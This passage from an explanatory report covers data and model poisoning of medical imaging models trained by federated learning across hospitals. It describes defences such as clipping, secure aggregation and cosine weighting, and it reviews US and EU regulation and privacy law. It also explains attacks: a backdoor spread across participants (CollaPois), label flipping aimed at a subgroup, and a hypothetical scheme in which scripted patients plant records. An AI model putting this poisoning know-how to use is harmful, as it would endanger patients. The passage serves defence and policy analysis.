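Centred clipping limits how far each hospital can move the result without discarding any update. In the five-hospital example, with a starting point of 0 and a limit of 2, the server treats −9 as −2, and the average is $(4-2)/5=+0.4$. In runs without an attacker, this method scored within 0.2 points of equal-weight averaging on the two six-site datasets and higher than it on the heart disease data. When the largest site attacked, the attack itself lowered the score by at most 2.9 points on the heart and skin data, but by 8.7 on the breast cancer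 data.

A method that keeps more of a specialist hospital's update also keeps more of an attacker's. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* describes an attack that exploits this, called CollaPois, which spreads a backdoor among several participants and hides behind the natural differences between them. An unusual update is therefore a reason to ask the hospital to recheck some of its labels and compare its images with its archive, but is not enough reason to exclude it.

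### Hidden updates

The server's access to individual updates is itself a privacy risk. Raggio and colleagues tested whether someone at the server could work out which patients' scans a centre had used for training. The attack separated those patients from others with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, though the attacker already had the scans and only needed to learn where they had been used.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) explains that pairs of participants agree on random numbers that cancel out in the sum. In each pair, one hospital adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. For example, the first and second hospitals might agree on 40, the second and third on 25, the third and fourth on 13, and the fourth and fifth on 31.

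| Hospital | True update | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41 |
| 2 | 1 | −14 |
| 3 | 1 | −11 |
| 4 | 1 | 19 |
| 5 | −9 | −40 |
| Sum | −5 | −5 |

The server can still calculate the mean, −1, but the median of the numbers it receives, −11, is meaningless, and the attacker doesn't stand out. In the MRI study, secure aggregation lowered the AUROC of the privacy attack to between 0.23 and 0.56 without reducing image quality. An attacker who knew to reverse the ranking would turn the 0.23 into 0.77, so the lowest value is somewhat less reassuring than it looks. Secure aggregation doesn't protect against poisoning.

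Encryption that allows calculations on hidden numbers could in principle provide both. *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the efficient kind can only do simple operations such as addition, which is enough for a mean but not for a median. The kind that allows any calculation is often at least 85 times slower. Sorting and comparing are especially slow, according to *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), because the calculation must take the same time for all numbers to keep its timing from revealing anything about them.

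A less demanding option is for each hospital to prove that its hidden update is below a certain size. In the example, a limit of 1 would rule out −9, and the attacker could do no worse than −1, which leaves a mean of +0.6. An update trained on flipped labels would usually pass this check. RoFL, one system for such proofs, still requires a separate cryptographic commitment for every number in the update, and the MRI model has about 27 million. In another system, EIFFeL, doubling the number of hospitals roughly quadruples the communication.

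Other systems carry out more of the robust methods on hidden data. BREA and ByzSecAgg divide the calculation among several parties and use a version of Krum, while SEAR relies on a protected area of the server's processor. *ByzSFL* has each hospital compare its own update with a reference update that the server has computed from a small trusted dataset. The hospital's weight in the average is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

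The cosine is 1 if two updates point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A hospital that sends −9 when the reference is +1 therefore has a cosine of −1 and gets a weight of 0. The hospital then proves that it calculated the weight correctly, without revealing the update. Fan and colleagues claim that this is about 100 times faster than existing ways to combine both protections.

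With a trusted dataset, the server also no longer depends on an honest majority of participants. The method in Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, needs only an honest server and one honest participant, though it was tested only on general image datasets. In medicine, someone would have to supply suitable patient data, and a reference dataset drawn from adults would still put a children's hospital at a disadvantage.

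Lesaignoux and colleagues address the problem of a dishonest server instead. Their system uses proofs that take minutes to let outsiders confirm that the server excluded outliers and averaged the remaining updates as agreed. The outsiders learn nothing about individual updates, but the server still sees them all, so the system doesn't resolve the conflict between privacy and inspection.

Hospitals can test the shared model without inspecting any individual update. After every round, each hospital receives the new weights and can measure the false negative rate in its own subgroups, using labels it trusts. This can reveal harm to its patients even with secure aggregation, but it would miss a backdoor and wouldn't identify the attacker. To find the attacker, the hospitals could repeat a round with one of them left out. In the example, the sum of all five updates is −5 and the sum without the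 fifth hospital is +4. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives the fifth hospital's update, −9, which identifies the attacker but also reveals what secure aggregation was meant to hide.

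## Are medical device makers required to run these checks?

Neither US nor EU law requires a device maker to run a particular check for flipped labels, altered images, changed settings or edited weights. US law requires makers of certain devices to have processes that keep those devices secure. The EU's AI Act names poisoning as a threat, but its duties for medical devices don't start until 2 August 2028. Much of the rest is official advice that makers don't have to follow.

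### United States: one statute and several guidance documents

The binding rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress enacted it in December 2022 for "cyber devices", according to *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Broadly, these are devices with software that can connect to the internet. According to MedDeviceGuide, a website for device makers, the maker's duties include having processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and supplying a software bill of materials. Breaking these rules is a prohibited act.

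How far this protects training depends on what counts as a "related system". A server that sends updates to the device clearly counts, but it is much less clear whether the computer used to label X-rays three years earlier does. If it doesn't, a maker could comply without restricting access to its label table. The bill of materials covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software, so it could help a hospital find products that contain a faulty version of a toolkit such as MONAI, but it wouldn't reveal a flipped label or a changed class weight.

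The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, publishes guidance on meeting such rules. Knobbe Martens, another law firm, quotes the agency's standard statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". A maker can therefore comply with the statute in another way, though it will probably have to explain its choice.

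Three guidance documents matter here:

| Guidance | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity in medical devices | Final, reissued February 2026 | Security information in applications, including section 524B |
| Planned changes to AI devices | Final, August 2025 | Changes after the FDA has authorised a device |
| AI-enabled device software | Draft of January 2025, still a draft in May 2026 | Design, development, maintenance and applications |

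The cybersecurity guidance has changed little in the past year. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025) announced a final version in June 2025, and FDA has since replaced that version with one dated 2026. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the agency used its procedure for minor revisions, partly to match new quality management rules, so the 2026 date does not indicate new requirements on poisoning.

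The AI guidance is the most relevant of the three and the least settled. Morrison Foerster (2025) summarises the draft as recommendations for designing, developing, deploying and maintaining AI devices, and for what to include in an application. FDA put the final version on its "B-list" for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines that list as guidance the agency intends to publish "as resources permit". *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described the document as a draft on 2 May 2026. Makers should check whether a final version has appeared since then, though it would also be advice rather than a requirement.

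FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers changes that a maker plans in advance, such as retraining on data from new patients. According to Knobbe Martens, the plan describes what the maker will change and how it will assess the result. A plan could catch many targeted attacks if it required the maker to measure sensitivity in each subgroup after every retraining and compare it with the previous version's.

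A plan that requires only good overall results could let the same attack through. In the earlier example with 10,000 X-rays, overall sensitivity fell by only 2.4 percentage points, so the retrained model would pass if the plan allowed a three-point drop.

### European Union: poisoning by name, but not yet

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, makers of high-risk AI systems must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. Model poisoning here means tampering with pretrained components used in training. Although the Act requires these measures, Abtahi and colleagues write that it and the EU's Medical Device Regulation lack specific requirements for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail.

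The technical standards that are supposed to provide the practical detail are late. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, cites this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Its preamble also describes the risks that these duties address, including "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties". That phrase covers a hospital technician who alters images before they reach the maker, but it may not cover the maker's own engineer, who can change a class weight with ordinary access. The Act's risk and quality management duties could still cover tampering by the engineer.

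Article 10 comes closer to requiring one of the checks in practice. Training, validation and test data must meet quality criteria, and makers must have ways to detect, prevent and correct biases likely to affect health and safety. If someone flips half of the positive labels in one group of patients, the resulting model has this kind of bias. A maker that measures false negative rates by group could therefore find the attack without suspecting one, though the same measurements would miss a backdoor.

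The EU considered exempting medical devices from most of these duties but decided against it. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) proposed moving the device regulations to another part of the AI Act's list of product laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that this would have exempted devices from most of the Act. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the Council rejected the move on 7 May 2026. The final text moves only machinery. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

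Taylor Wessing confirm that the remaining duties for AI in products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Many summaries also give 2 December 2027, but that date applies to a separate list of high-risk uses.

Only some hospital software is covered. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that device. Software used only for convenience or efficiency doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. For example, a pneumonia classifier can clearly endanger health by missing patients, but a program that only arranges a radiologist's screen probably can't.

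Older products may stay outside the rules for years. If a maker sells the first unit of a classifier in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model after August without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. The European Union text doesn't make clear whether retraining on new patients counts as a significant design change, and retraining is when poisoned data could enter an existing product. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include software for some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

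The Commission can also narrow the duties. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where makers may rely on product law instead of particular requirements in the AI Act, including those in Articles 10 and 15. This applies only where the product law gives at least equal protection. If Abtahi and colleagues are right about the Medical Device Regulation, it would be hard to argue that the regulation already protects equally well against poisoning.

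The maker of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with any company that supplies a model or component for it on the information and technical access the maker needs. This could help the maker find out how the supplier trained the starting weights. However, the duty doesn't apply to suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Many developers start with such public weights and would have to investigate them without the supplier's help.

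### What the rules mean for each attack

Section 524B may lead a maker to run one of these checks, but only if an assessment of its product's risks shows a need for it. The AI Act goes further by setting duties on poisoning, data quality and bias, but it lets the maker choose which checks to run.

| Attack | US section 524B, in force now | EU AI Act, for devices from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Silent on labels; risk assessment only if the labelling system counts as a related system | Measures against data poisoning where appropriate, and a duty to look for harmful bias |
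| Altered images or records | Silent on training data; the same condition applies | Measures against data poisoning where appropriate, and quality criteria for the data |
| Changed settings | Risk assessment for the installed device; unclear for training | Risk assessment under the general duties |
| Edited weights | Risk assessment for the installed device; unclear before release | Measures against model poisoning where appropriate, for pretrained weights; general cybersecurity duties for finished ones |

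US law is easiest to apply to edited weights, because the weights are part of the product. A maker that assesses how someone could tamper with an installed device has an obvious reason to sign the weights file and have the device verify the signature. The law is hardest to apply to flipped labels, because they corrupt the model during training, long before there is a device to protect.

Makers can use NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks to assess the risks, but it is a reference work and imposes no requirements. It covers label flipping aimed at a subgroup, which a maker could overlook if it thinks of poisoning only as a drop in overall accuracy.

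### Does privacy law prevent detection?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes poisoning harder to find, because detection can require comparing records across many patients or several hospitals. In one hypothetical scheme, 200 to 500 people book real appointments over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Software adds the visits to patient records, which are later used to train a model. Each visit looks normal, so only a comparison across patients could expose the pattern. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence in this scenario as low and list no precedent for it.

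For the United States, they cite the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law (45 CFR 164.501 to 164.512). It lets hospitals use patient data for their operations or for research under conditions that can include ethics board approval, removal of identifying details and data-use agreements. From the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they cite Article 6 for limits on using data for a new purpose, Article 9 for the special protection of health data, and Article 22 for limits on automated decisions.

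The same laws also permit much of this work. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that section 164.512 of the US rules and Articles 6(1)(f) and 9(2)(i) of the GDPR allow data processing for health care operations and legitimate security interests. Hospitals would have to set up formal monitoring and document their reasons, but Abtahi and colleagues call these requirements "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

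Most of the checks in earlier sections don't require a hospital to share anything. The hospital can compare training images with its own archive, ask a second radiologist to re-read some of them, or count positive labels by annotator. Article 22 is also a weak objection to these checks. Abtahi and colleagues read it as restricting automated analysis that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Flagging a training record for review doesn't change the patient's care, although turning away a patient because of a suspicious pattern of visits would.

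Comparing hospitals is harder, but often each needs to share only two totals: how many patients in a subgroup had the disease, and how many of those the model missed. Suppose a model normally misses 20% of pneumonia patients in a subgroup, and poisoning raises this to 50%. A hospital with six such patients would expect about three misses instead of one, but even without poisoning, about one such hospital in ten would see three or more by chance. Ten such hospitals together would expect 30 misses among 60 patients instead of 12, which chance can't plausibly explain. Very small counts can sometimes identify a patient, but secure aggregation could hide each hospital's numbers and reveal only the sums.

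The privacy argument is strongest for the scheme with scripted patients, because totals wouldn't expose it and someone would have to link individual visits across clinics. Abtahi and colleagues also claim that most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. They support this with a single article from 2019, so it is uncertain how much of the delay in finding an attack comes from privacy law. Contracts can also prevent hospitals from investigating a vendor's product, as in their scenario of a poisoned commercial model.

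Article 4a, a newer rule that the *Omnibus* added to the EU's AI Act, lets makers of high-risk systems use specially protected data, such as a patient's ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data won't work. Hospitals that use the systems have the same option, but the article doesn't require them to use it. The rule makes it easier to test subgroups that ordinary records don't identify. However, the maker or hospital can't pass the data to anyone else and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An investigator trying to trace who altered the records might need the protected data for longer.

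More specific rules could come from the European Health Data Space, an EU project that Abtahi and colleagues describe as connecting the health data systems of 27 countries through federated learning. The Commission has until March 2027 to adopt measures to put it into operation. Abtahi and colleagues want these to include adversarial testing, security certification for vendors and robust averaging of updates. If the Commission agreed, participants would have to use particular defences instead of choosing their own.
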